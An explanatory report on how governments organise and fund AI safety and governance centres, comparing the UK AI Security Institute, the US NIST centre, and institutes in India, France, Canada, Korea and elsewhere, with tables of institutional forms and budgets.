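# Centres of excellence in AI safety and governance: how governments fund them and what they do for national research capacity

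## What a centre of excellence is and why governments created them for AI safety

A centre of excellence is an organisation or network that receives concentrated, multi-year funding and a named mission to do leading research and strengthen the field around it. Research funders have used the form for about three decades. Since 2023, governments have applied it to the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) through state institutes that test AI models, laboratories shared by several universities, and new units inside existing research bodies. The UK and the US moved first, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union followed within about a year.

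A centre of excellence differs from an ordinary grant or a university department in four ways: the money goes to one place, is secure for several years, comes with a stated mission, and is meant to benefit people outside the centre. A project grant typically pays one researcher or a small team to answer a particular question, and ends when the project does. A department has permanent staff and running costs but no single mission. Langfeldt, Benner and colleagues (2015), in *Excellence and growth dynamics*, studied twelve centres in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden and described their money as a mixture of project grant and core funding, which covers an organisation's running costs and its own programme. The money can pay for research, equipment, recruitment and training, but it runs out, and applicants have to win it in open competition. The eight schemes that funded those centres paid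 between €0.5 million and €16.5 million per centre per year, for five to ten years.

Benefit to others is the loosest of the four conditions. Borlaug and Gulbrandsen, in *Researcher identities and practices inside centres of excellence*, note that funders expect economic gains and help with society's problems as well as good research. Yet the design favours those who are already strong. According to Langfeldt and colleagues, the chosen centres are meant to build up a cumulative advantage, in which success brings money, staff and attention that make further success more likely. A country gains much more from this if the centre trains people and makes tools that others use than if it mainly draws good researchers away from other places. Hellström, Jabrane and Brattström (2018), in *Center of excellence funding*, observed that users of this funding instrument commonly assume that concentrating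 money brings benefits, and seldom investigate how.

### Origins in research policy

The model grew out of a change in how governments fund research. They moved money from universities' core budgets into competitive project grants, and then, partly in response to growing competition for talent, began to give some units large sums for long periods. The OECD's 2014 study *Promoting Research Excellence* called these schemes "research excellence initiatives". According to FCT, the Portuguese science funder, which contributed to the study, more than two-thirds of OECD countries had them. *Evaluating Centres of Excellence* (Bergström and Österberg, 2021) found that ten years was a fairly common term, and that every Nordic funder it examined reviewed its centres after about five years to decide whether to continue funding them. The model comes from the natural and life sciences. *One model fits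 all?*, a study of Norwegian centres, contrasts these fields with the humanities, where scholars work more on their own and coordinate less. Much AI governance research is closer to the humanities in this respect, so the model may suit it less well than it suits a testing laboratory.

### Frontier models, evaluations and two kinds of research

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given moment. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 applied the word "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Which models count as frontier therefore changes with every major release. To study them, a centre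 needs current models, expensive computing power, and staff whom frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also like to hire.

Most of the government centres do their work through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers choose a risk, such as help with cyberattacks, turn it into tasks they can score, and compare the model's scores with those of other models or people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method to compare closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The size of the gap gives officials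 a rough idea of how long they have before an ability they have seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone. Low scores deserve more caution than high ones, because a model may have an ability that the testers failed to draw out.

Safety research is technical. It studies whether a model behaves as its makers intend (alignment), whether people can oversee and restrain one that does not (control), and whether its safeguards stop misuse. Governance research examines which laws, standards, company rules and international agreements should apply to AI and who should enforce them, using methods from law, economics and political science. The two fields depend on each other and overlap in evaluations. For example, a law that forbids the release of models above some level of danger is of little use until somebody can measure that level.

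### The case for public money

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and if it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Much AI safety knowledge is a public good. Once somebody publishes a reliable test of whether a model will help to make a chemical weapon, every developer, regulator and university can use it, whoever paid for the work. Suppose the test costs £10 million to develop and is worth £4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain £20 million, twice the cost. But a company that paid for the test alone would lose £6 million, so each does better to wait for another to pay, and the test may never be developed. Governments can fund such work instead. For example, the AI Security Institute publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source so that other researchers can use it and build on it.

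This argument holds for some safety research but not all of it. Companies have reason to pay for work that protects their products, because customers will leave a model that harms or embarrasses them. The shortfall is likely to be worst where the benefit goes to rivals or the public, as with shared test methods, independent checks on companies' claims, and the study of harms to people who never bought the product. Some findings are also unsafe to share freely, such as detailed accounts of how to defeat a model's safeguards, which would help attackers too. Governments, like companies, have a reason to wait for each other and spend too little, because each country benefits from tests that another has paid for.

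The public-goods argument favours one centre over a hundred separate grants only if the work also comes in large, indivisible pieces. That claim has some merit for work on frontier models. The AI Security Institute lists among its resources more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before their release, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. A government would probably struggle to arrange all that separately for each of several dozen research groups. The case for a centre is weaker for work that needs only published models and an ordinary budget, which includes much governance research.

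The other main argument is that governments need their own experts to judge AI models. Without them, a government has to rely on what companies tell it about their products, and the Bletchley declaration conceded that the models' capabilities are "not fully understood". One reason for a dedicated body, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), is that the models change quickly and governments have a lot of catching up to do.

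In London in November 2026, for example, AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about the state of the technology (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors told him there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development, and that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also judged current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Without such an institute, the Prime Minister would have had to ask the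 companies whose methods were in question, or academics who had probably not seen the unreleased models. AISI's independence is limited, however, because its early access to models depends on the companies' cooperation.

Ministers have had economic motives too. When the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, announced a new Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that trusted testing tools would help to speed up the adoption of AI (NPL, 2026). In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented money for AI security partly as a way to give investors confidence and make the country less dependent on others. These aims can be compatible with safety, but they can also lead a centre to favour work that industry finds useful, even if the market would have paid for it anyway.

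### One label, several kinds of body

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its funding, mission and support for outside researchers fit the definition of a centre of excellence, but the government created it without a Nordic-style funding competition and can reshape it. Araujo and colleagues found the same basic form in the UK, the US and Japan: a technical body inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does some similar work, but it is a regulator.

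The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, by contrast, is a partnership, which the government launched in November 2024 with more than £8 million. Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, described it as a new "centre of excellence". It has a narrower subject than AISI and works by adding people and projects to four existing organisations. Plexal, an innovation company, brings in industry. The University of Oxford started with ten doctoral students working on the security of AI systems, the Alan Turing Institute studies how to detect interference with models, and Queen's University Belfast provides a workshop where companies and academics can collaborate.

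The phrase "centre of excellence" can also refer to a service that the state buys from a laboratory, as with the Centre for AI Measurement. The science ministry, DSIT, asked for "a centre of excellence" to speed up the creation of testing tools in its contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). It awarded the work directly to the National Physical Laboratory's operating company for four years, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*, the entry on the government's procurement site. The Treasury's plans of October 2026 use the phrase for an "AI Centre of Excellence" in Manchester to develop talent.

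A university can also give itself the title. Northumbria University (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had launched "a pioneering centre of excellence" in responsible AI. Two months later Newcastle University (2025), in the same city, approved a Newcastle Centre for AI Safety. One of the seven work packages in the proposal is to prepare joint bids for money from the UK's public research funder, the European Commission and industry. Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety* also lists "capacity building (grant acquisition)" as part of the centre's work. It reports outside support including a partnership with the computer maker Lenovo worth at least £200,000, a collaboration with Singapore Design University, and access to £2.5 million in flexible funding through the National Edge AI Hub, an existing research network with the same director.

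In a Nordic scheme, a group wins the money and the title together, whereas Newcastle's centre got its title early, partly to attract money. This isn't improper, and the researchers may well do good work. But measuring a country's research capacity by counting centres gives Newcastle's centre the same weight as AISI.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The US announced an institute the same month. Japan set one up in February 2024, and the EU opened its AI Office early that year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By October, Araujo and colleagues had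 counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research followed in November 2024.

In February 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and later that year the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US center has been unsettled since. In July 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that its director had resigned after three months. In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) used a new abbreviation for the center, and in early November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The UK meanwhile kept adding bodies. It added the Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026 and announced a Fundamental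 AI Research Lab in March. The lab is meant to rethink how developers build AI and has no particular safety mission, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026). On 24 October HM Treasury announced more money for AISI, an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats, and a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

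## How governments organise a centre

Where a government puts a centre determines who directs it, what it can pay its staff and how easily a later minister can change its work. Most centres created since 2023 take one of four forms: a unit inside a ministry, an office inside a measurement or standards agency, a publicly funded university or research institute, or a network of existing bodies. Few have their own legislation, so most depend on the support of the current government.

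### What the first institutes had in common

In 2024, the British, American and Japanese institutes, which Araujo and colleagues called the "first wave", were all technical government bodies that focused on safety and had no power to regulate.

Because the institutes focused on safety, they stayed out of most AI policy, such as AI in hospitals, which a health ministry is better placed to handle. They hired specialists for the technical work. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on making AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Being part of government probably helped the institutes get access to models, since a company that refuses a voluntary test may face a compulsory one later. It may also have let them see sensitive information from other agencies.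 Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' lack of regulatory power as mostly an advantage, because it spared small expert teams the procedures and political fights of making binding decisions.

Institutes with all four features could still do very different amounts of work. By October 2024 only the UK had published substantial evaluations. Japan's institute, which sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency under the economy ministry, had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its foreign partners' tests. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names and now put more weight on national security.

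The EU's AI Office does much of the same work as AISI but also enforces the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU in the International Network. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself if the documents are not enough, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date from August 2026. A developer can therefore be fined for refusing the Commission, while refusing AISI loses it some goodwill. The Office has to work more formally, because each step needs a legal basis and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. It is also harder to redirect. The Commission can reorganise its own staff, but changing the Office's duties requires the European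 Parliament and the member states to change the law.

### A unit inside a ministry

The UK's AISI is the clearest case of a centre inside a ministry. It sits directly within the science ministry and was set up without an Act of Parliament. Ministers set its remit and can change it by announcement, as they did with its name in 2025. This freedom also let the government set up the institute within seven months of announcing a taskforce.

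The AI Security Institute's leadership combines officials and outsiders. In mid-2026 the institute listed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. Its chair was the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. An advisory board includes national security figures and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. In November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed the institute's letter to the Prime Minister as directors. Leung's two roles give the institute direct access to the centre of government but also tie it closely to the government of the day.

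Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many people from frontier developers, so AISI adds a technical allowance to salaries. In 2025 it advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of it from the allowance, which is still far below what the companies pay. The institute compares itself to a start-up inside government. It can also offer researchers work that few other public employers can, including what it calls "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. No British law obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so a company could restrict or end that access.

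### An office inside a measurement agency

The US put its institute a level lower, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory under the Commerce Department. NIST develops technical standards that companies may adopt, but it does not regulate companies. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, the center is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director.

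Changing the institute's name and mission in 2025 took only a decision by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and announced that the institute would become a center for standards and innovation. It would be industry's main point of contact in government, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and oppose foreign rules the administration thought burdensome. The 2026 renaming changed much less. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

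Much of the center's agenda comes from outside NIST. Lutnick gave the center its role as industry's contact, and the president's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, first reported by The Information, for three of the center's officials to move to the White House. The director's post has also been insecure. ABC News reported that one director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the NIST director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet.

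Staff must be US citizens and work in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The centre has six teams, covering AI agent security, AI use in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier model assessment, and partnerships. At the end of September 2026, none of the teams was hiring. Outsiders can sometimes join by other routes. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements as well as federal hiring, and the applied systems team takes research associates through a National Academies programme.

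Developers give the center access to models by voluntary agreement, as in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the center, renamed under the Trump administration, had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

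The UK's Centre for AI Measurement has the same kind of host, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), but it rests on a four-year contract and has a different job. It works on AI assurance, which means finding and reducing a system's risks before they reach businesses or the public. NPL says the centre will help companies and researchers develop and pilot assurance tools, and wants it to become an "independent national resource". NPL runs the work, within the purpose set by the contract. Much of this work doesn't require unreleased models, so the centre depends less than AISI on the goodwill of frontier developers. The ministry can end the arrangement by not renewing the contract, though the laboratory and its expertise would remain.

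A measurement agency has practices that suit testing, such as careful methods and internal review of publications, and long-standing links with the committees that write international standards. The US case suggests that these practices offer little protection once senior politicians take an interest in the results.

### The House bill to put the US center into law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), which would give the US center a basis in law. The bill lists one Democrat and three Republicans as its first co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members amended the bill to add work on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and the study of AI systems that carry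 out AI research on their own.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the main text before those additions, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days. That would be the body's fourth name, although a clerical clause still uses the second. A secretary could no longer abolish the center or drop its listed duties simply by announcing it, but this protection would expire with the section five years after enactment.

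Other provisions would change how the center works:

- **Staff.** The secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring rules, with basic pay up to the level of the vice-president's salary.
- **Access to models.** Testing would stay voluntary. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate that company.
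- **Influence.** The director would have a place in White House discussions between agencies on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- **Foreign partners.** The center could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries.
- **Accountability.** Two congressional committees would receive a yearly report on its budget, goals, measures of success and shortages of staff.

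The bill would do less for the center's independence. The Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director within three months. The bill sets no fixed term, requires no Senate confirmation and gives no protection against dismissal, so it would not have prevented the 2026 turnover. The director "may" publish the center's evaluations but would not have to, which would allow the kind of silence that ABC News reported in November. The secretary could also study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency.

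Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte himself proposed raising the bill's authorised budget from $20 million to $100 million a year and removing its cap on expert hires. He withdrew both amendments, saying that the right numbers were not yet clear. Authorising a budget only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the funds each year.

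PolicyRisk's unofficial tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in August. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported on 15 September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

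S. 3952, a Senate bill, would also put the center into law, and has a section on hiring technical experts. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a broader House package that, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), also leaves the choice of director to the Commerce Secretary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the package would let the center pay experts above normal government limits, but that civil society and labour groups objected to its override of state AI laws. H.R. 9363 avoids that dispute, which probably helps explain its unanimous committee vote.

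### A university or research institute with public money

Singapore saved time by naming an existing research centre as its AI safety institute in May 2024 instead of setting up a new body. The Digital Trust Centre had opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 to work on technologies such as privacy protection. The new title did not necessarily change the centre's research, and a few months later Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had come to resemble the British and American institutes.

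South Korea put its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. The safety institute opened in November 2024 under Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security. Korea is unusual in giving its institute a legal basis. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science minister. A later government could still change the institute's priorities, but having one no longer depends on a single minister's announcement.

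The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, has an office in the federal industry ministry and divides its research between two other organisations. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs, while CIFAR, a research charity that already ran much of Canada's AI strategy, has a programme for independent researchers. CIFAR chose Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist in Toronto, to lead the programme. This split lets officials commission tests they need without choosing the questions that academics study, and it means that no one person directs all the work.

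Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, launched the Responsible AI Research Centre in December 2024 with the University of Adelaide (now part of Adelaide University) and the South Australian government. The centre's four themes are tracing AI-generated content to trusted sources, making AI safe in robots and other physical settings, building systems that can detect the limits of their knowledge, and building systems that can model cause and effect (CSIRO, 2024). Researchers can study these broad scientific problems without access to companies' unreleased models.

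Less than a year later, the Australian government decided it needed a separate institute. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) reported that the new body would evaluate emerging AI abilities, advise where laws need updating and help ensure AI companies comply with Australian law. The government planned to open it in early 2026. Its role is broader than that of the first-wave institutes and closer to that of the regulators. The two Australian bodies meet different needs, since academics can spend years studying how a system expresses uncertainty, while a minister may need advice within days of a model's release.

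Researchers at a university centre usually work for the university, on its pay scale, and many junior researchers have contracts that end when a grant does. They can publish more freely than civil servants, and they train students, which a ministry seldom does. But few universities can pay what a frontier developer offers, and a company has less reason to show an unreleased model to a campus laboratory than to a government. Public funders can change the centre's direction when its grant comes up for renewal. If they end the grant, the professors and students can continue with other funding, though they may no longer share a mission.

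### India's hub-and-spoke institute

India had a different starting point from Britain, with many capable engineering schools but no single laboratory that could take on the whole subject. Its priorities also differed. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that discussions there centred on what AI could do for health, education and agriculture, although people also recognised the importance of safety.

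Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 and said it would follow a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. A division of the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company under the ministry, runs the mission. The spokes are universities, research institutes and private partners that take on projects under the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" heading. The institute operates under the cabinet's approval of the mission and under project agreements, and has no statute of its own.

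The mission sets the research agenda through calls for proposals. It chooses subjects, invites teams to apply and funds the ones it selects. In October 2024, before it had an institute, it chose eight projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur on making generative models forget particular data, one at IIT Roorkee on artificial data that could reduce bias, and one at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on bias in health care. A second round in 2025 put more weight on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, and included work on forged voices at IIT Kharagpur. The hub can therefore redirect research without dismissing anyone, by choosing different subjects for the next call.

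India chose subjects that suit its design of spreading the work among existing institutions. Each problem is small enough for one or two university groups, and the teams can work on most of them with public models and ordinary data. Several are also problems that foreign laboratories are unlikely to prioritise, such as how a system performs in Indian hospitals or across the country's many languages. Spreading the work also gives more students a chance to enter the field. A single laboratory in Delhi would have had to recruit many of its staff from the same universities.

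Frontier testing is harder to divide in this way. If a developer offers a model for two weeks before its release, somebody has to assemble a team at once, secure the computers and agree on who may see the results. A university with a grant for deepfake detection has no obligation to drop that work. Sharing an unreleased model with many campuses would also increase the chance of a leak. The hub could keep its own small testing team and send less sensitive questions to the spokes. Without such a team, it would probably have to rely on foreign institutes' tests or test only models that are already public.

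Staffing follows the same division, with mission officials handling coordination while academics stay employed by their universities and keep teaching. A spoke can hire project researchers for the length of a grant, but it cannot promise them a career in AI safety. This arrangement makes the network inexpensive to start and easy to extend, but it gives the hub limited control over how quickly anyone works. The mission also subsidises researchers' access to computing chips, which eases one of the shortages universities face.

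The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 proposed that an AI Governance Group of senior officials coordinate policy, an expert committee advise the group, and the safety institute provide research, testing and technical advice. The institute's work would inform decisions made by regulators. If ministers lost interest, they could stop issuing calls and close the hub, but the spokes would still exist and the universities would keep whatever skills the spokes had gained.

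### Networks in France and China

France's network consists of bodies that already belong to the state or depend heavily on it. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed an AI Evaluation Center as the French counterpart to the first institutes. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, without creating a new legal entity. INESIA brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly.

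Each member of INESIA keeps its own head, budget and staff. France gained a body to represent it abroad without recruiting a new workforce. The steering bodies can agree on common projects, but a member's own ministry may want the same specialists for other work. Ending INESIA would require little more than having its members go back to working separately.

Chinese institutions have used a looser form. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had no strong links to government, and they could not tell whether its projects were new or work that its members would have done anyway. A second body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its backers presented it as China's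 counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its early role seems to have been mainly to give foreigners a Chinese contact. The members do the research with their own staff and models, so it matters less to them whether the association has a laboratory, but outsiders cannot easily tell which results to credit to it.

### The independent non-profit chosen for the AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government has chosen a form outside these four for its newest laboratory. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with enough autonomy to work at the speed of a frontier company. It will detect biological threats and try to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its scientific advisory committee will have members from universities, industry and charities. The announcement of 24 October 2026 did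 not specify whether the lab would be a charity or another kind of non-profit company, who would appoint its board and director, or what powers the committee would have.

An "independent" lab can be set up in several ways. A non-profit can usually set its own salaries, sign its own contracts and accept gifts more easily than a ministry can. The government wants the lab to receive philanthropic as well as public money, which would be awkward for a unit inside the Cabinet Office. Ministers can still direct the organisation through its board if they appoint the members, but if the board chooses its own members, ministers have to rely on the conditions attached to their funding.

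Funding conditions can let a minister change the priorities of a body that is legally separate from the state. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is an independent charity that relies heavily on public money. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to concentrate on defence and national security, and made clear that its future funding was at stake. Its chief executive resigned two months later. Kyle did change the institute's priorities, although this took longer than renaming AISI.

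The lab will get its models through partnerships. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to their models as part of commitments worth up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to" provide access to its models, a weaker promise. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will supply models and expertise. The lab will also work with the UK's health security, animal health and defence science agencies. Its founders will have to decide which partners may see dangerous biological results, and an independent organisation may need stricter rules for this than those a government laboratory already has.

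| Form | Examples | Strengths | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | AISI (UK) | Quick to create; close to decisions; can negotiate early access to models | Ministers can redirect it by announcement; access is voluntary |
| Office inside a measurement or standards agency | US center at NIST; Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (UK) | Experience of testing; links to standards bodies | Lower rank in government; exposed to political change or the end of a contract |
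| University or research institute | Digital Trust Centre (Singapore); Korea's institute; CIFAR programme (Canada); Responsible AI Research Centre (Australia) | Trains students; freer to publish; skills can outlast the grant | Slow to answer urgent questions; usually less access to unreleased models |
| Network of existing bodies | IndiaAI Safety Institute; INESIA (France); China AI Safety and Development Association | Uses skills that a country already has; wide reach; inexpensive to start | Weak control over members; hard to assemble a team for secret or urgent tests |
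| Independent non-profit | AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | Free to set pay and accept gifts; some distance from ministers | Governance not yet settled; depends on funders and partner companies |
| Regulator, for comparison | EU AI Office | Can demand information and impose fines | Slower and more formal; companies can challenge its decisions in court |

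## How the money is provided

AI safety centres get support in five main ways. Core funding covers a centre's running costs and its own programme, and competitive grants pay for particular projects. Stage-gated funding arrives in instalments, each dependent on a review. Pooled international funds combine money from several countries and donors, and companies make in-kind contributions such as computing credits, access to models and staff time. AISI uses four of the five. It has core funding, gives grants to outside researchers, leads a pooled fund and relies on companies for access to their models. Official announcements often add different kinds of support together, although a centre can do much more with some kinds than with others.

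### Core funding

In Britain the Treasury and the ministries settle core funding at a spending review, which sets budgets for several years. The June 2025 review gave AISI £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) announced that AISI would have £66 million in the financial year to March 2026 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The Treasury counts research as capital spending, and the review set capital budgets a year further ahead than budgets for day-to-day costs.

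DSIT said this funding was "to maintain current operations", so it planned no growth. In May 2026 DSIT (2026) told Parliament that the institute's £60 million for 2026/27 was £9 million, or 13%, less than the previous year's final budget, which must therefore have risen to about £69 million. Inflation also reduces the value of a flat budget. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million bought in 2026/27, and AI researchers' pay has probably risen faster than prices in general.

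The Chancellor, John Healey, reversed the cut by adding £120 million in his Budget of 28 October 2026 (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). HM Treasury did not say what period the sum covers. It was more specific about some smaller items, including £23 million "over three years" for an AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for studying AI's effect on jobs (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*).

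The missing dates matter a good deal to AISI. If the Treasury spreads the £120 million over the three full financial years left in the plan, AISI's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI gets it all in two years, its budget will double to £120 million a year and then return to £60 million. The total to March 2030 is £360 million either way, provided the government also keeps to the earlier plan. But a centre can offer permanent posts if the money is spread over three years, while with a two-year increase it would do better to buy equipment, sign short contracts and give grants.

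Even the dated part of the plan could change. Parliament votes each year only on a department's totals, so ministers decide how much AISI receives. DSIT reserved the right to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and cut those that underperform. It asked readers to treat its figures as a guide.

According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Prime Minister abolished DSIT in July 2026, divided its work among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. DSIT had published its four-year plan less than nine months earlier. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would bring more uncertainty and a loss of focus. AISI seems to have benefited from the change so far, since the £120 million followed three months later, but the ministers and officials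 who agreed its original budget no longer oversee it.

Core funding suits this kind of work well because a centre can hire people before it knows what they will need to study, and can put them on a new model the day a company offers it, faster than any grant competition could fund the work. But core funding depends on the continued interest of a few ministers, and a cut can go almost unnoticed. The 13% reduction in AISI's budget appeared as one line in a long memorandum, with the explanation that it was "in line with the Spending Review settlement".

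The US center has an even shorter funding horizon, because Congress funds its parent agency, NIST, one year at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for a group of agencies that includes the Justice Department, NASA and NIST. The center receives a tiny part of that money, and its share depends on what the two houses agree and how NIST divides its budget. Congress often finishes its spending bills after the financial year begins on 1 October, so the center's director may not know the year's budget until the year is well under way.

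### Budgets in other countries

No other national institute has announced funding on AISI's scale. The table separates annual funding from sums that governments promised once or for a fixed period.

| Body | Annual money | One-off or fixed-term money | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m planned for 2025/26; £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £120m, years not specified | October 2025 (annual); October 2026 (one-off) |
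| US center | Up to $10m in fiscal year 2024; $20m a year proposed in H.R. 9363 | – | March 2024; June 2026 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | C$50m over five years | November 2024 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | – | A$29.9m | December 2025 |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | – | About ₹205m over five years, for the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" heading | March 2024 |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | – | S$50m, before it became the safety institute | June 2022 |
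| EU AI Office | Staff paid from the European Commission's budget | About €9m for outside technical help with AI safety | 2025 |
| Japan's institute | Paid through the Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | Since February 2024 |
| South Korea's institute | Paid through the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | Since November 2024 |

Canada's C$50 million averages C$10 million a year, or about £5.5 million at the exchange rate used in a July news release (Government of Canada, 2025). This is roughly one-eleventh of AISI's planned core budget. Differences in local costs are too small to explain the gap. With the smaller budget, Canada has to choose a few subjects and rely on partners for the rest.

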